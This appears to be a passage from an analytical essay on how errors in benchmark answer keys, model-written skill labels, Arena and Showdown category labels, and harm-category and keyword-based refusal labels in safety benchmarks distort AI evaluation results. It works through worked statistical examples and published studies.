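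The 95% figure needs some caution because GPT-5.4 made the final judgement after combining the outputs of several strong models. The method uses strong models both to flag questions where their answers differ from the key and to judge whether the key is wrong, so an error the models share would affect both steps. Land and Bikel also assumed that the answer keys of GPQA Diamond, a set of expert-written science questions, were correct, so their results provide no evidence about its quality.

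Reward models are trained to predict which of two responses people would prefer. On preference questions that the method flagged, one such model, Skywork-Reward V2, agreed with the faulty keys 78% of the time, compared with 38% for its peers. Skywork-Reward V2 may have seen the questions in training, or its developers may have tuned it too closely to public benchmarks. Either way, faulty keys raise its score relative to models that answer correctly, which can affect rankings.

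The same thing can happen without memorisation. *Pervasive Annotation Errors Break Text-to-SQL Benchmarks and Leaderboards* (2026) corrected part of BIRD, a benchmark in which a system turns a plain-language question into a database query. For a system called CHESS, 26 answers changed from wrong to right and four from right to wrong. For another, SFT CodeS-15B, the numbers were nine and three. CHESS gained credit on all three questions where CodeS lost it, so the same errors in the old keys had raised one system's score and lowered the other's. Across all the systems tested, the new ranking correlated only weakly with the old one.

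*BenchMarker* (2026) removed questions with writing errors from 12 multiple-choice benchmarks and found much smaller changes in rank. Ten models moved by at most two places, though this was still more than when the same number of questions was removed at random. The changes may be smaller than in BIRD because poor wording makes a question worse for every model, while a wrong key helps whichever model makes the matching mistake. Neither result shows how much faulty questions change rankings in general, and an evaluator can measure the effect on a given benchmark only by rescoring the models on checked questions.

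### Skill labels written by a model

A subject label such as "physics" doesn't show whether a model failed a question because it didn't know the physics, misread the graph or made an arithmetic mistake. Labelling the skills each question requires could help, but labelling difficult questions by hand is slow and expensive.

*Unearthing Skill-Level Insights for Understanding Trade-Offs of Foundation Models* (Moayeri, Balachandran and colleagues, 2024) used GPT-4o to label the skills needed for about 46,000 questions from 12 benchmarks, most of which include images. For each question, GPT-4o wrote a step-by-step solution and gave the skill used in each step several names, from general to specific, such as "visual recognition", "symbol identification" and "treble clef recognition". This produced 128,000 different names. After merging near-duplicates, the researchers had 332 skills with at least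 100 questions each.

They then compared three models whose overall accuracy differed by only 0.4%. Gemini 1.5 Pro was 18% more accurate than the average of GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet on questions labelled "computing molar mass" and 19% less accurate on those labelled "applying constitutional law". GPT-4o's strengths included identifying traffic signals, where it led by 16.7%.

Because a question usually needs several skills, a low score on one skill can be due to weakness in another that often appears with it. To check this, Moayeri and colleagues turned individual solution steps into short questions that test one skill, such as "What are the notes?" for a piece of sheet music. They asked each question five times and counted how often a model contradicted itself. Across 60 skills, contradictions were more common where the skill score was lower (correlation −0.675). This is decent evidence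 that many of the low scores reflect a real weakness in the named skill.

The skill scores also predicted performance on new questions. When the researchers sent each question to whichever of the three models had done best on other questions requiring the same skills, accuracy on MMLU-Pro was 62.9%, compared with 59.5% for the best single model. They compared this method only with using one model throughout or choosing one at random. Choosing a model by subject, such as one for all the law questions and another for all the chemistry questions, might have worked just as well, in which case the finer skill labels would have added little.

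### What a relevance check leaves out

Moayeri and colleagues checked whether each skill label was relevant to its question. Three other models judged 94.1% of a sample of skills relevant, and human reviewers judged 95.7% of 640 skills relevant. The rate was about the same for questions that GPT-4o had answered incorrectly, which is reassuring because evaluators most want to understand hard questions.

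These figures measure precision. A reviewer who sees a question labelled "trigonometry" can judge whether the label fits, but never sees the trigonometry questions that lack it. A labeller that named only one obvious skill per question could score 100%.

The researchers acknowledge that their skill lists may be incomplete. They argue that omissions matter less than wrong labels because random omissions don't affect a skill's measured accuracy. That is correct, but there is good reason to doubt that the omissions are random. The researchers also say that many skills become apparent only in the solution. Questions in which the need for a skill is hard to see are probably harder for the tested model too. If the labeller omits the skill from those questions, its measured accuracy will be too high, as the refusal rate was when the keyword rule missed the disguised prompts.

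Some evidence suggests that the skill lists depend on the labelling method. When the researchers asked GPT-4o for skills directly, without a solution, it listed 6.3 per question instead of 10.0. The longer method deliberately gives each skill several names, so the difference doesn't mean that GPT-4o missed a third of the skills. To measure omissions, reviewers could list the necessary skills for a random sample of questions before seeing the model's list. They could also pick one skill and look for it in questions that don't have that label.

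An average can also hide a weak category. Kang, Cho and Kim (2026), in *SkillRet*, had Claude Sonnet 4.6 sort 17,810 agent "skills" into six categories. (As in the earlier study of risk ratings, these are packages of instructions, not abilities that a question tests.) Experts reviewed 200 of the assignments and on average accepted 95.5%:

| Category | Files reviewed | Accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Software engineering | 120 | 97.5% |
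| AI agents | 20 | 91.7% |
| Business and planning | 20 | 96.7% |
| Data and machine learning | 15 | 82.2% |
| Content creation | 15 | 93.3% |
| Information retrieval | 10 | 100% |

Software engineering makes up 60% of the sample, so the average mostly describes that category. The small categories have too few files to support a firm conclusion. With 15 files, the true rate for data and machine learning could plausibly be anywhere from about 55% to 95%. Ten out of ten for information retrieval is compatible with a true rate of about 70%.

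Even if every file in the information retrieval category belonged there, the category could still be incomplete. Software engineering makes up 62.2% of the collection, so if 2.5% of its files are misplaced, about 280 files belong elsewhere. In the worst case, they all belong in information retrieval, which has only about 550 files and would then be missing a third of its true members. If each file can have only one category, reviewers can settle this by recording the correct category for each file they reject.

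### Estimating ability from a table of skills

A model's average score on the questions that need a given skill can be lowered by weakness in other skills those questions need. Cognitive diagnosis models, which come from educational testing, are designed to separate the effects of different skills. They use a table called the Q-matrix, which has a row for each question, a column for each skill and a 1 wherever a question needs a skill. From this table and each test-taker's right and wrong answers, they estimate which skills the test-taker has mastered.

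A simple version, DINA, assumes that a test-taker either has or lacks each skill and needs every skill listed for a question to solve it. A test-taker who has them all may still slip and answer wrongly, and one who lacks any of them may guess correctly. Suppose the chance of a slip is 10% and the chance of a correct guess is 20%. A language model answers four of five algebra questions correctly, but only one of five questions that need algebra and geometry. If each combination of skills was equally likely beforehand, DINA gives a 96% probability that the model has mastered algebra and a 2% probability that it has mastered geometry.

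Now suppose the labeller overlooked geometry, so the table lists only algebra for all ten questions. Because the model answered five of the ten correctly, omitting geometry lowers the method's estimated probability that the model has mastered algebra from 96% to 5%.

An extra label has the opposite effect. If the model had taken only the five algebra questions, and the table wrongly listed geometry for them too, four right answers would give a 96% probability that it had mastered geometry, even though no question tested it. With the correct table, the probability would have stayed at 50%.

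These calculations take the slip and guess rates as known, but in practice analysts estimate them from many test-takers. If a question's label omits a required skill, its estimated slip rate may be unusually high, because test-takers who seem to have every skill it needs keep failing it. That would reduce the error caused by the omission and alert analysts to it. Both benefits are smaller if the labeller omits the same skill from most of the questions that need it, because few correctly labelled questions then remain as evidence that the skill matters.

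### SkillEval

*SkillEval* (Arda, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) applied a more flexible model of this kind to 3,811 language models and 9,523 questions from five benchmarks. Mastery of each skill can take any value from 0 to 1, and a neural network learns how the skills combine to produce a correct answer. To create the Q-matrix, GPT-4o-mini listed an average of 2.9 skills per question, and a clustering program merged the 13,276 resulting phrases into 100 skills.

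Three annotators with engineering degrees reviewed 780 skill-question pairs, and a majority accepted 652 (83.6%). This is well below the 95.7% for Moayeri and colleagues' labels, but the standard was stricter because the annotators had to decide whether the question *required* the skill, and a skill can be relevant without being necessary. Their Krippendorff's alpha was 0.71, which is high enough only for tentative conclusions. As Arda and colleagues acknowledge, the review didn't test for missing skills.

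The names of the merged skills can also mislead. The skill named "Quadratic Formula" covers 451 questions. An example in the paper is to find the domain of √(√(x² − 16) − 3), which means solving x² ≥ 25 and doesn't require the quadratic formula. The annotators saw revised names, so their acceptance rate doesn't apply to labels like this one.

Another test suggests that the Q-matrix, which is built from the skill labels, depends heavily on whether the labeller is given a reference solution. The researchers used GPT-4o-mini to relabel 2,470 mathematics and science questions with and without one. Two runs without the solution shared 73% of the words in their labels, but a run with the solution and one without it shared only 37%. A second model, used to compare the quality of the labels, favoured neither set overall. The solution may have revealed skills that the question alone did not, or it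 may have led GPT-4o-mini to describe one particular method.

Arda and colleagues report that their skill estimates are very stable, with an average correlation of 0.96 between training runs. In Krippendorff's terms, this correlation shows stability but not accuracy, because every run used the same Q-matrix and a wrong entry would affect all of them in the same way.

The estimates are useful for prediction. Choosing a model for each new question based on its skills gave 65.7% accuracy, compared with 61.6% for always using the strongest model. But the predictions were about equally good whether the researchers used 50 skills or 500, scoring between 0.716 and 0.721 on the usual measure of how well a method separates right from wrong answers. Good predictions are therefore weak evidence that these particular 100 skills are the right ones.

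The most direct test was whether a model's estimated mastery of a skill predicts its accuracy on new questions labelled with that skill. The average correlation was 0.73, but much of this was because strong models tend to be good at everything. The correlation fell to 0.35 after the researchers controlled for overall accuracy, and to 0.135 after they controlled for accuracy on each of the five benchmarks. It fell to 0.021 when they controlled for accuracy on the benchmarks' 38 subtasks, such as algebra or spotting who is lying.

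The subtask labels that came with the benchmarks could thus already predict almost everything the skill estimates could. Better skill labels might add more, since errors in the Q-matrix would also weaken this correlation. Until someone shows that they do, an evaluator with reliable subtask labels has little reason to replace them with a language model's list of skills.

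## Category rankings on public preference leaderboards

Visitors to Arena (formerly Chatbot Arena, then LMArena) type whatever prompts they like, so the prompts don't come with subject labels, as benchmark questions usually do. Visitors vote in contests between two anonymous models, called battles, and Arena uses the votes to calculate a score for each model. A model with a 100-point lead over another wins about 64% of the time. To rank models on creative writing or maths, Arena recalculates the scores using only the votes from battles labelled with that category.

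### How Arena labels its prompts

The procedure, which Arena's *Definitions, Methods, and Insights* calls Label Bench, starts with a checklist that defines the category. Staff turn the checklist into a prompt for a language model and test it by hand. One or more strong models then label a random sample of 2,000 to 5,000 battles, and their labels serve as the reference. Staff can optionally check some of these labels. They then try a smaller open model on the same sample and adjust it until its precision and recall are high. That model labels the whole collection, which had over two million prompts in 2024.

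The checklists are narrower than the category names. The prompt "Find the derivative of" a given function counts as maths, but "Explain what a derivative is" doesn't. A school choosing a model to tutor maths would probably care about both.

The "hard prompts" category contains prompts judged to meet at least six of seven criteria, including specificity, domain knowledge and creativity. In *Introducing Hard Prompts*, Li, Chiang and Dunlap (2024) had Llama-3-70B-Instruct judge over a million prompts, and about 20% qualified. Such a high cut-off makes misses likely. A labeller that recognises each criterion 90% of the time, independently of the others, will find all six in only 53% of the prompts that meet exactly six.

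### The creative-writing figures

The creative-writing rates quoted earlier (96.1% accuracy, 66.7% precision and 96.6% recall) are enough to reconstruct the two-by-two table. For every 100 true members, the labeller misses 3.4 and lets in about 48 intruders, so it makes about 52 errors. Errors make up 3.9% of all prompts, so true members must make up 3.9 / 0.52, or about 7.6%. Out of 10,000 prompts, that gives:

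| | Reference: creative | Reference: other | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labelled creative | 730 | 364 | 1,094 |
| Labelled other | 26 | 8,880 | 8,906 |
| Total | 756 | 9,244 | 10,000 |

The labeller's category is therefore nearly 50% larger than the reference category. Chance agreement is 83%, so kappa is about 0.77, which supports only tentative conclusions under Krippendorff's rule. NPV is 99.7%, so by the earlier shrinkage formula, nondifferential errors would reduce a gap to about 66% of its true size. A model that wins 60% of its creative-writing battles and 50% of its other battles would appear to win 56.7% of the creative-writing ones. Its advantage would fall from about 70 Arena points to 46.

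The real shrinkage is probably smaller. Arena's definition of creative writing excludes "write a thank-you email" but includes "write a humorously sarcastic thank-you email", so many of the prompts wrongly labelled as creative writing may be ordinary writing requests. A model that is good at stories is likely to be fairly good at emails too. If this model won 57% of its battles on the wrongly labelled prompts, its score on all the prompts labelled as creative writing would be 59%, a point too low.

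These figures measure agreement with GPT-4o-mini, which supplied the reference labels, not accuracy against human judgement. Labels from careful human readers could raise or lower the precision. If the readers agreed with the labeller on half of the 364 prompts that only it accepted, precision would rise to 83%. If they rejected all 364, plus a tenth of the 730 prompts that both models accepted, it would fall to 60%.

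### A new labeller and new reference labels

In 2025, the site replaced Llama 3 70B with DeepSeek V3 as its labeller. It also changed the reference labels. Four larger models from different developers now voted on each prompt, and a prompt belonged to a category if at least two of them said so. The precision and recall below come from LMArena's *A Deep Dive into Recent Arena Data*, and the last two columns follow from its published rates:

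| Category | Precision | Recall | Kappa | Share of a true gap that remains |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Creative writing | 87.6% | 85.6% | 0.85 | 86% |
| Maths | 83.2% | 89.8% | 0.85 | 82% |
| Instruction following | 88.6% | 69.8% | 0.74 | 82% |
| Hard prompts | 79.1% | 59.9% | 0.51 | 55% |

The labeller was weakest on hard prompts, missing two in five of them. If its errors were nondifferential, they would nearly halve the measured gap between a model's results on hard and other prompts. Hard prompts are also the largest of the categories whose shares LMArena reported, making up 37% of recent prompts.

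The old labeller's creative-writing results show how much the reference labels matter. Against the four-model vote, Llama 3 70B had a precision of 84% and a recall of 82%. In the earlier test, which used GPT-4o-mini's labels as the reference, Llama 3.1 70B had 67% and 97%. The published rates imply that the labeller put about 11% of prompts in the category both times. The main difference is that the four-model vote labelled about 11% of prompts as creative, while GPT-4o-mini labelled 7.6%. The two tests used different samples and slightly different versions of Llama, so they aren't strictly comparable, but much of the apparent gain in precision probably came from using a reference that put more prompts in the category. Requiring three votes instead of two would have lowered precision again.

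Changing the labeller also changed which prompts were in each category. On the 2025 test sample, the old labeller put 28% of prompts under instruction following and the new one put 14% there, compared with a reference share of 18%. LMArena attributes most of the category's decline on the site to this switch. It also reports a substantial rise in hard prompts, but the same table implies that switching labellers alone would have raised their share from 26% to 31%.

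### Labels that depend on the responses

Arena assigns some of its labels with rules instead of language models. In 2024, it identified coding battles by searching the prompt and the responses for code blocks, programming keywords and commands, so the competing models could affect whether their own battle counted as coding.

Suppose visitors ask how to remove duplicate names from a list, without mentioning code. A model replies with a short script to half of them and wins 70% of those battles. It gives the other half advice about spreadsheets and wins 40%. Its opponents never reply with code. The model wins 55% of these battles overall, but its coding win rate is 70% if only battles containing a script count as coding. A rival that always gives spreadsheet advice and also wins 55% gets no credit in the coding ranking. If visitors disliked unexpected scripts, the bias would lower the model's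 coding win rate instead of raising it.

A perfectly accurate code detector wouldn't fix this, because which of a model's results count would still depend on whether the model's answer contains code. Labelling only the prompt would fix it, but would miss some coding requests that are obvious only from the answer.

In October 2025, Arena narrowed the rule for its coding category and applied the new rule to old battles. According to Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* (2026), the old rule had included prompts that resembled code but had nothing to do with coding, such as ones formatted in Markdown. The new rule made the category smaller and, in Arena's view, more accurate. It is unclear whether code in the responses still counts toward the category.

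Arena also offers a ranking that excludes battles in which either model refused to answer, and in 2024 it used its keyword rule to find them. Suppose two models each refuse a tenth of their prompts, lose all of those battles and win half of the rest, against opponents that never refuse. Both win 45% of their battles overall. One refuses with a stock phrase, so the rule removes its refusals and its win rate rises to 50%. The other politely changes the subject, so the rule misses its refusals, which still count as losses, and its win rate stays at 45%. The second model therefore scores about 35 points lower because of how it words its refusals.

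A similar problem affected Agent Arena, a ranking that Arena launched in June 2026 for models that carry out tasks with software tools. Among other things, it measured how many attempts a model needed to recover from a failed command, using a set of rules to identify failures. In October, Arena said the rules had sometimes flagged correct tests and empty searches as failures, and had missed real errors that some commands had hidden. It replaced the rules with a language model that uses each command's purpose and outcome to identify failures.

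At the same time, Arena switched to counting failures per command. The old measure covered only sessions where something had gone wrong, so a model that never failed got no credit. It may also have been unfair to strong models that failed only on the hardest commands, since recovering from those would take longer. Many models' results shifted, but the size of the shift doesn't show how bad the old labels were, because both changes took effect together.

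### Expert prompts and other newer categories

As Arena has added categories, it has kept the same basic method of recalculating its rankings on a labelled subset. For image questions, Arena can give a message several category tags or none. Arena has also had seven categories for web development since May 2026, according to its *Product Changelog* (2026).

The Expert category, introduced in November 2025, contains 5.5% of prompts. Arena says it identifies these prompts by their depth of reasoning and specificity, but its announcement gives no precision or recall. Because the category is so small, if the labeller wrongly included just 2% of non-expert prompts, they would make up about a third of it.

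It is also unclear whether "expert" describes the prompt or the person. Arena (2026) says in a help page that expert contributors write these prompts, which doesn't match selection by reasoning depth and specificity. A prompt's content doesn't reliably show whether its author is an expert, since a student can paste in a difficult research question and a surgeon can ask for a recipe. If Arena selects by content, the ranking shows which models do best on demanding prompts, but not necessarily which models experts prefer.

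The expert category separates models that have similar overall scores. In Arena's *Studying the Frontier*, an analysis of data from December 2025, Claude Opus 4.5 scored 1460 in the general ranking and Grok 4.1 scored 1465, but Opus led by 105 points on expert prompts. Ordinary prompts mislabelled as expert can't explain this lead, because they would have narrowed it. If they made up a third of the category, the true lead would be more than 150 points. Labelling errors could have inflated the lead only if they were related to the votes, for example if the labeller favoured a style of prompt that suits Opus.

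Arena added three overlapping categories for agent tasks in August 2026. Work contained 69.1% of tasks, Chat 39.0% and Code 38.8%. Some models that did well on Code, including DeepSeek V4 Flash, dropped more than 20 places on Chat. The boundary between Chat and Work partly depends on purpose, because "everyday research" belongs to Chat and "professional research" to Work. Arena's example of a Chat task is a request for a deep search of news and studies on chronic fatigue syndrome. A doctor could send the same request for work, and a labeller would have little evidence of its purpose.

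Arena has also tried deriving categories from the data. In *Arena Explorer*, Tang, Angelopoulos and Chiang used software to group about 52,000 prompts by similarity of meaning, then had a language model name each group from 20 examples. They chose the examples that fitted each group best, and the method also assigns leftover prompts to the groups, so a name can make a group seem more uniform than it is. When they changed the model that measures similarity, prompts about AI moved out of programming into their own category. Neither grouping is wrong, but a model's "programming" score could differ between them.

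### Difficulty labels on Showdown

Scale AI, a company that supplies data and evaluations to AI developers, runs a similar leaderboard called Showdown. Registered users chat with a model of their choice and are sometimes invited to compare its reply with another model's. Scale AI's *SEAL Showdown Technical Report* (2025) shows that Claude models ranked lower when they used extended thinking, which means using more computation to reason before answering. Claude Sonnet 4, for example, scored 1075 without extended thinking and 1033 with it.

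Scale then split the battles between the two versions by prompt difficulty. Thinking helped on harder prompts but had little effect on easier ones, and there were too few hard prompts to change the overall ranking. If the difficulty labels are right, this result is useful for deciding when to use extra reasoning.

A language model assigned the difficulty labels on a five-level scale, from questions that most people with a primary education could answer to olympiad problems. Scale AI published the model's full instructions, so readers can judge the definitions, but it reported no comparison with human labels. Under its privacy rules, no researcher reads raw user messages, which makes such a comparison harder, but people could still label versions with the personal details removed.

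The instructions define difficulty largely by the education needed to answer, which isn't quite the same as the amount of reasoning needed. Scale's example of a "high" difficulty prompt asks for a comparison of two attention mechanisms in language models, which a well-informed model could answer mostly from memory. Battles also take place in the middle of conversations, so if the labeller sees only the latest message, such as "now prove the second part", it may have little information about how hard the task is.

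Random labeling errors would make Scale's finding understate the benefit of thinking on hard prompts. Suppose responses written with thinking win 60% of battles on prompts that are actually hard and 50% on the rest. If the labels were as inaccurate as Arena's hard-prompt labels, and hard prompts were as common as on Arena, the 10-point difference would appear as about 5.5 points. Some of the benefit on hard prompts would be counted in the easier groups.

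A false finding would require a more specific kind of error. For example, thinking might win 60% of battles on long prompts and 50% on short ones, with difficulty making no difference. Suppose half the prompts are long, and difficult prompts are equally common among long and short ones, but the labeller calls 30% of long prompts difficult and only 10% of short ones. Thinking would then win 57.5% of the "difficult" battles and 54.4% of the others. The 3-point difference between the labelled groups would be real, but it would come from prompt length, not difficulty. Scale could test for this by comparing prompts of similar length.

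Arena's data offer some independent support. In a December 2025 analysis, the median thinking model scored 15 points higher on expert prompts than overall, while the median non-thinking model scored 9 points lower. Arena used different labels and voters from Scale, so a shared labelling mistake is less likely. But Arena compared different models, and thinking models tend to be newer, so thinking may not be the only cause. Claude Opus 4.5 gained more on expert prompts without thinking than with it. Scale's comparison of two versions of the same model is better evidence about the effect of thinking, although Scale's labels need more testing.

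### Professions on Showdown

Scale also labels its users by profession. In *How Profession Shapes LLM Usage*, Gu, Jeong and colleagues (2026) had a language model assign each user to one of 12 professions based on the latest job title in their résumé. Profession helped predict votes in about 108,000 battles, with a test statistic of 393, compared with about 209 expected by chance. After they accounted for the prompt's topic, the statistic fell to 305, still well above chance. They gave no error rate for the profession labels.

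Random errors in the profession labels, such as labelling some lawyers as engineers, would make the professions look more alike, so they can't easily explain the result. Errors in the topic labels could help to produce it. If the labeller puts some legal prompts under business, accounting for topic removes only part of the difference between legal and other prompts, and the remainder looks like an effect of being a lawyer. Broad topics cause the same problem even when the labels are correct, because a nurse and a runner can ask very different questions about health. Votes by the same person also tend to be similar, so the usual test overstates the certainty of the result. There is good evidence that profession matters, but weaker evidence that it matters beyond the kind of question asked.

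Gu and colleagues also compared software engineers with everyone else on 32,535 coding battles and found that engineers rated four Claude 4.5 models more highly. The comparison group included data and IT specialists, many of whom write code for a living. If their preferences are similar to the engineers', the difference between people who code professionally and people who don't is larger than reported.

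Arena introduced eight occupational rankings in November 2025, including one for medicine and healthcare, but they sort prompts by field rather than by the user's occupation. Most people who ask about a field may not work in it. On Showdown, healthcare professionals sent only 11% of the health prompts, and legal professionals sent less than 4% of the legal ones. The healthcare professionals asked more about surgery and psychiatric treatment, and the public asked more about exercise and sleep. If Arena's visitors are similar, a hospital that consults its medical ranking will mostly see which models the public prefers for questions about their own health.

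### The case for category rankings

In 2024, Arena compared its category rankings using Kendall correlations, which measure how often two rankings put a pair of models in the same order. The correlations were all fairly high. In most pairs, then, the same model probably leads both inside and outside a category, and mediocre labels are unlikely to reverse the models' order.

High correlations between category rankings are not evidence that the labels are good, because labels assigned at random would also produce almost identical rankings, as would categories that share many of the same battles. The pattern of the correlations is better evidence, because the rankings for coding, maths and hard prompts agreed more closely with one another than with the ranking for creative writing, which would not happen with random labels. The labels clearly carry real information, although the true differences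 between categories may be larger than the published ones.

Arena also lets outsiders look for mistakes. It has published the code for its classifiers and the data from its Label Bench tests, and in 2025 it released 140,000 conversations with their votes and category tags. *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation* (2026) reports that Arena's ranking software is open source. Researchers could have people relabel some of the released conversations and estimate how much the category scores would change. These conversations are only a fraction of the total, which is enough to check the labels but not to recalculate the live rankings exactly.

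Scale keeps the votes behind its rankings private to stop developers from tailoring their models to them. This is a reasonable precaution, but it means that only Scale can check how many of the prompts labeled "difficult" are actually difficult. Scale could publish error rates from a human check of these labels without releasing any conversations.

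## Harm categories and refusal labels in safety benchmarks

Safety researchers usually choose a benchmark's categories first and then write or collect prompts to fill them, whereas Arena has to sort prompts after people have typed them. HarmBench, a widely used set of harmful requests, has seven content categories, including cybercrime, misinformation and harassment. A model fails a prompt if it complies with the request.

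Readers tend to treat a high failure rate in one category as a specific weakness. If the category is cybercrime, a developer might add training examples about it, and a customer might add a filter for it. These responses make sense only if models behave differently on cybercrime than on other harms, the category has enough correctly sorted prompts, and the method for detecting failures works equally well in every category.

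### The HarmBench audit

In October 2026, Stewart, Botter and colleagues tested whether a single tendency to refuse harmful requests could explain HarmBench results, in *Searching for "Harmful Refusal"*. They used data from HELM Safety, a Stanford leaderboard, covering 81 models and 398 items. Two language models, both among the 81 tested, had scored every response. Stewart and colleagues counted a response as a pass only if both gave it full marks. The average pass rate was 67%.

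If one tendency explains all the results, a model's position on a single scale and the difficulty of each item should be enough to predict them. Stewart and colleagues fitted several statistical models to 80% of the results and used them to predict the rest. They scored the predictions by log-loss, which is 0 for perfect predictions and 0.69 for giving every outcome a 50% chance. The last column below converts log-loss into the probability that each statistical model typically gave to the correct outcome (a geometric average).

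| Statistical model | Log-loss | Typical probability given to the actual result |
|---|---|---|
| One factor, basic version | 0.470 | 63% |
| One factor, best version | 0.322 | 72% |
| Three factors: direct requests, requests inside a longer scenario, copyright | 0.258 | 77% |
| Seven factors: HarmBench's content categories | 0.255 | 77% |

The basic one-factor model's score of 0.470 makes the one-factor explanation look worse than it is. A simpler one-factor model, which treats all items as equally informative, scored 0.330. The basic model includes the simpler one as a special case, so it should match the results used to fit it at least as well, but the published fit statistics imply that it did worse. The fitting procedure probably missed a better solution. The fair comparison is between 0.322 and 0.258, and the three-factor model scored better in all five repetitions.

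Much of this advantage comes from the 100 copyright items, which ask for protected text. Stewart and colleagues point out that a model's result on these items depends mostly on what it memorised in training. Without these items, separating direct requests from scenarios consistently lowered log-loss, but only from 0.293 to 0.278, which raises the typical probability from 75% to 76%.

The audit found mixed support for HarmBench's categories. Sorting the prompts into seven kinds of harm predicted the results about as well as sorting them into three forms of request, and copyright is a separate group in both. Correlations among the other six categories were mostly 0.65 to 0.85, so a model that is weak on one harm tends to be weak on the rest. But the audit did not check whether the prompts were labelled correctly. Misplaced prompts would make the categories look more alike, so the high correlations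 could reflect similar behaviour or poor sorting.

The audit also compared 21 OpenAI models with 11 Anthropic models. Among models with similar overall scores, the two developers' results differed by more than chance on 13 items. Matching models by their scores within each form of request left only one such item, and matching within content categories left two, both in cybercrime. The differences may therefore have come from combining unlike items in one score, though Stewart and colleagues warn that the narrower matching could hide real differences.

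### Sampling error in small categories

HarmBench's smallest categories are general harm, with 22 items, and harassment, with 25. Suppose a model fails about a third of the items in these two and in copyright:

| Category | Failures | Failure rate | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| General harm | 7 of 22 | 32% | 16% to 53% |
| Harassment | 8 of 25 | 32% | 17% to 52% |
| Copyright | 32 of 100 | 32% | 24% to 42% |

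These intervals assume perfect labels and verdicts. Two equally safe models could easily differ by 14 percentage points on 22 items, and occasionally by 28. Small categories are also more likely to have a model's highest or lowest score, because their scores vary more. Removing one misplaced prompt can change the general-harm score by about 3 points.

### Agreement on harm categories

Berlin and Swanda (2026) report in *Improving Labeling Consistency with Detailed Constitutional Definitions and AI-Driven Evaluation* that HarmBench's paper and code name its categories but don't define their boundaries. Prompts that would count as non-violent crime in other safety taxonomies are spread across several HarmBench categories, including cybercrime and copyright. When Berlin and Swanda compared several definitions of non-violent crime on 392 HarmBench conversations, the labels differed on 21% to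 59% of the conversations. For hate speech, which is easier to define, the range was 0.3% to 2%.

They then gave human annotators and language models much longer definitions (the one for harassment runs to over 300 lines) and compared three people with three models from different developers. The people disagreed among themselves on 30% of conversations for non-violent crime, compared with 8% for the models. One common human mistake was to file a conversation only under a related category, such as financial harm, when the definitions allowed it to be filed under non-violent crime as well.

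For harassment, the people disagreed on only 4% of conversations, but that is 17 conversations, and HarmBench's whole harassment category has 25 prompts. The models were unanimous more often, which is good evidence that they apply a detailed definition consistently, but they may still share some misreadings.

Agreement figures for other safety datasets mostly cover whether something is harmful, not which harm it involves. *Paved with True Intents* (2026) had people relabel prompts from WildGuardMix, a dataset used to train safety classifiers, and reports a kappa of 0.55 for the label of harmful or safe. The study chose prompts that a classifier had got wrong, so agreement on typical prompts is probably higher. On BeaverTails, another common dataset, *Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability* (2026) found that any two language models gave conflicting safety labels to 10–20%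 of samples.

Agreement can also vary greatly between categories. In *DisaBench* (2026), a benchmark of harms to disabled people, annotators agreed well on which type of disability a prompt concerned (alpha 0.86). But their agreement by type of harm was close to chance for "pity" (kappa 0.09) and "erasure" (0.18).

### Malicious prompts and harmful exchanges

A prompt's label describes what the user asked for, but harm also depends on the model's answer. In *Separating Prompt Harmfulness from Interaction Safety via Partial Generation*, Mishra, Aggarwal and colleagues (2026) had seven open models answer about 6,000 prompts, 53% of which carried a "malicious" label from their source dataset. A language model then judged whether each response complied with a malicious intent, and classified 1,535 of the 41,944 exchanges (3.66%) as harmful. The prompt labels matched these classifications 50.5%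 of the time, with a kappa of 0.06.

Two people also labelled 1,050 of the exchanges:

| Labels compared | Agreement | Cohen's kappa |
|---|---|---|
| First person and second person | 92.6% | 0.66 |
| First person and judge | 95.4% | 0.83 |
| Second person and judge | 92.6% | 0.67 |
| Prompt label and judge | 62.8% | 0.27 |
| Prompt label and first person | 61% | 0.24 |
| Prompt label and second person | 57.4% | 0.17 |

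The 50.5% agreement between prompt labels and judgments of whole exchanges is close to the maximum possible, so it doesn't show that the labels are no better than chance. With 53% of prompts labelled malicious and under 4% of exchanges judged harmful, agreement could not have exceeded about 51%. Based on the published totals, roughly 97% of harmful exchanges began with a prompt labelled malicious, but only about 7% of exchanges that began with such a prompt were harmful. As a label for harmful exchanges, "malicious" therefore has excellent recall but very poor precision.

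The "malicious" label also has two meanings. In one source dataset, it marks a request for something harmful. In two others, which supply 84% of the prompts with this label, it marks a prompt injection, an attempt to override a model's instructions. An injection may not ask for anything dangerous, so a low failure rate on these prompts is weak evidence of how a model handles requests for weapons or malware.

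Models also failed on different prompts. Of the 509 prompts that produced at least one harmful response, 159 did so with only one model and 18 with all seven. A slice of "dangerous" prompts chosen from one model's failures would be a poor test of another model.

The human check supports the judge, but the judge flagged 15.5% of the checked exchanges, a far higher share than in the full data. Going by the first person's labels, the judge wrongly flagged about 2.8% of the safe exchanges. If that rate held for the full data, more than 1,100 of the judge's 1,535 flags would be false alarms. If exchanges were instead chosen for the check partly because the judge had flagged them, about 85% of the judge's flags would be right. Mishra and colleagues say only that they sampled 150 exchanges from each model, so either is possible.

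### Refusals found by keywords

Like Arena in 2024, many evaluations find refusals by searching responses for stock phrases. Yang, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Who Judges the Judges?*, did this in C-SafeQA, a Chinese safety benchmark with 9,415 risky queries. They separately labelled each response as safe, unsafe or disputed, using several language models and expert checks of a sample. The last column here follows from their published rates:

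| Model | Safe responses | Share of safe responses containing a refusal keyword |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 76.4% | 15% |
| Kimi-K2.5 | 71.6% | 41% |
| MiniMax-M2.5 | 87.1% | 60% |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 88.9% | 60% |

DeepSeek's 15% could mean that it rarely refuses and usually finds something harmless to say, or that it refuses in words that aren't on the list.

Differences in refusal keyword rates between harm categories are also hard to interpret. Among Qwen's clearly safe responses, 77.7% of those about sexual and vulgar content contained a refusal keyword, compared with 70.7% for violence and terrorism and 70.2% for illegal activities. Qwen may refuse sexual requests more often, or it may just use the listed keywords more often when it refuses them. Readers can't tell which, because Yang and colleagues didn't publish the keyword list or report its error rates.

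Differences in how a model phrases its refusals can create large false gaps in measured refusal rates. Suppose a model refuses 80% of requests about weapons and 80% of requests about self-harm. It turns down the weapons requests with "I can't help with that", and the keyword rule detects 95% of these refusals. It answers the self-harm requests with sympathy and a helpline number, and the rule detects only half of those refusals. The measured refusal rates are then 76% and 40%. This error is differential because the chance of missing a refusal depends on the category. Differences in phrasing between models can cause the same error, as in the earlier example of Arena's refusal rule.

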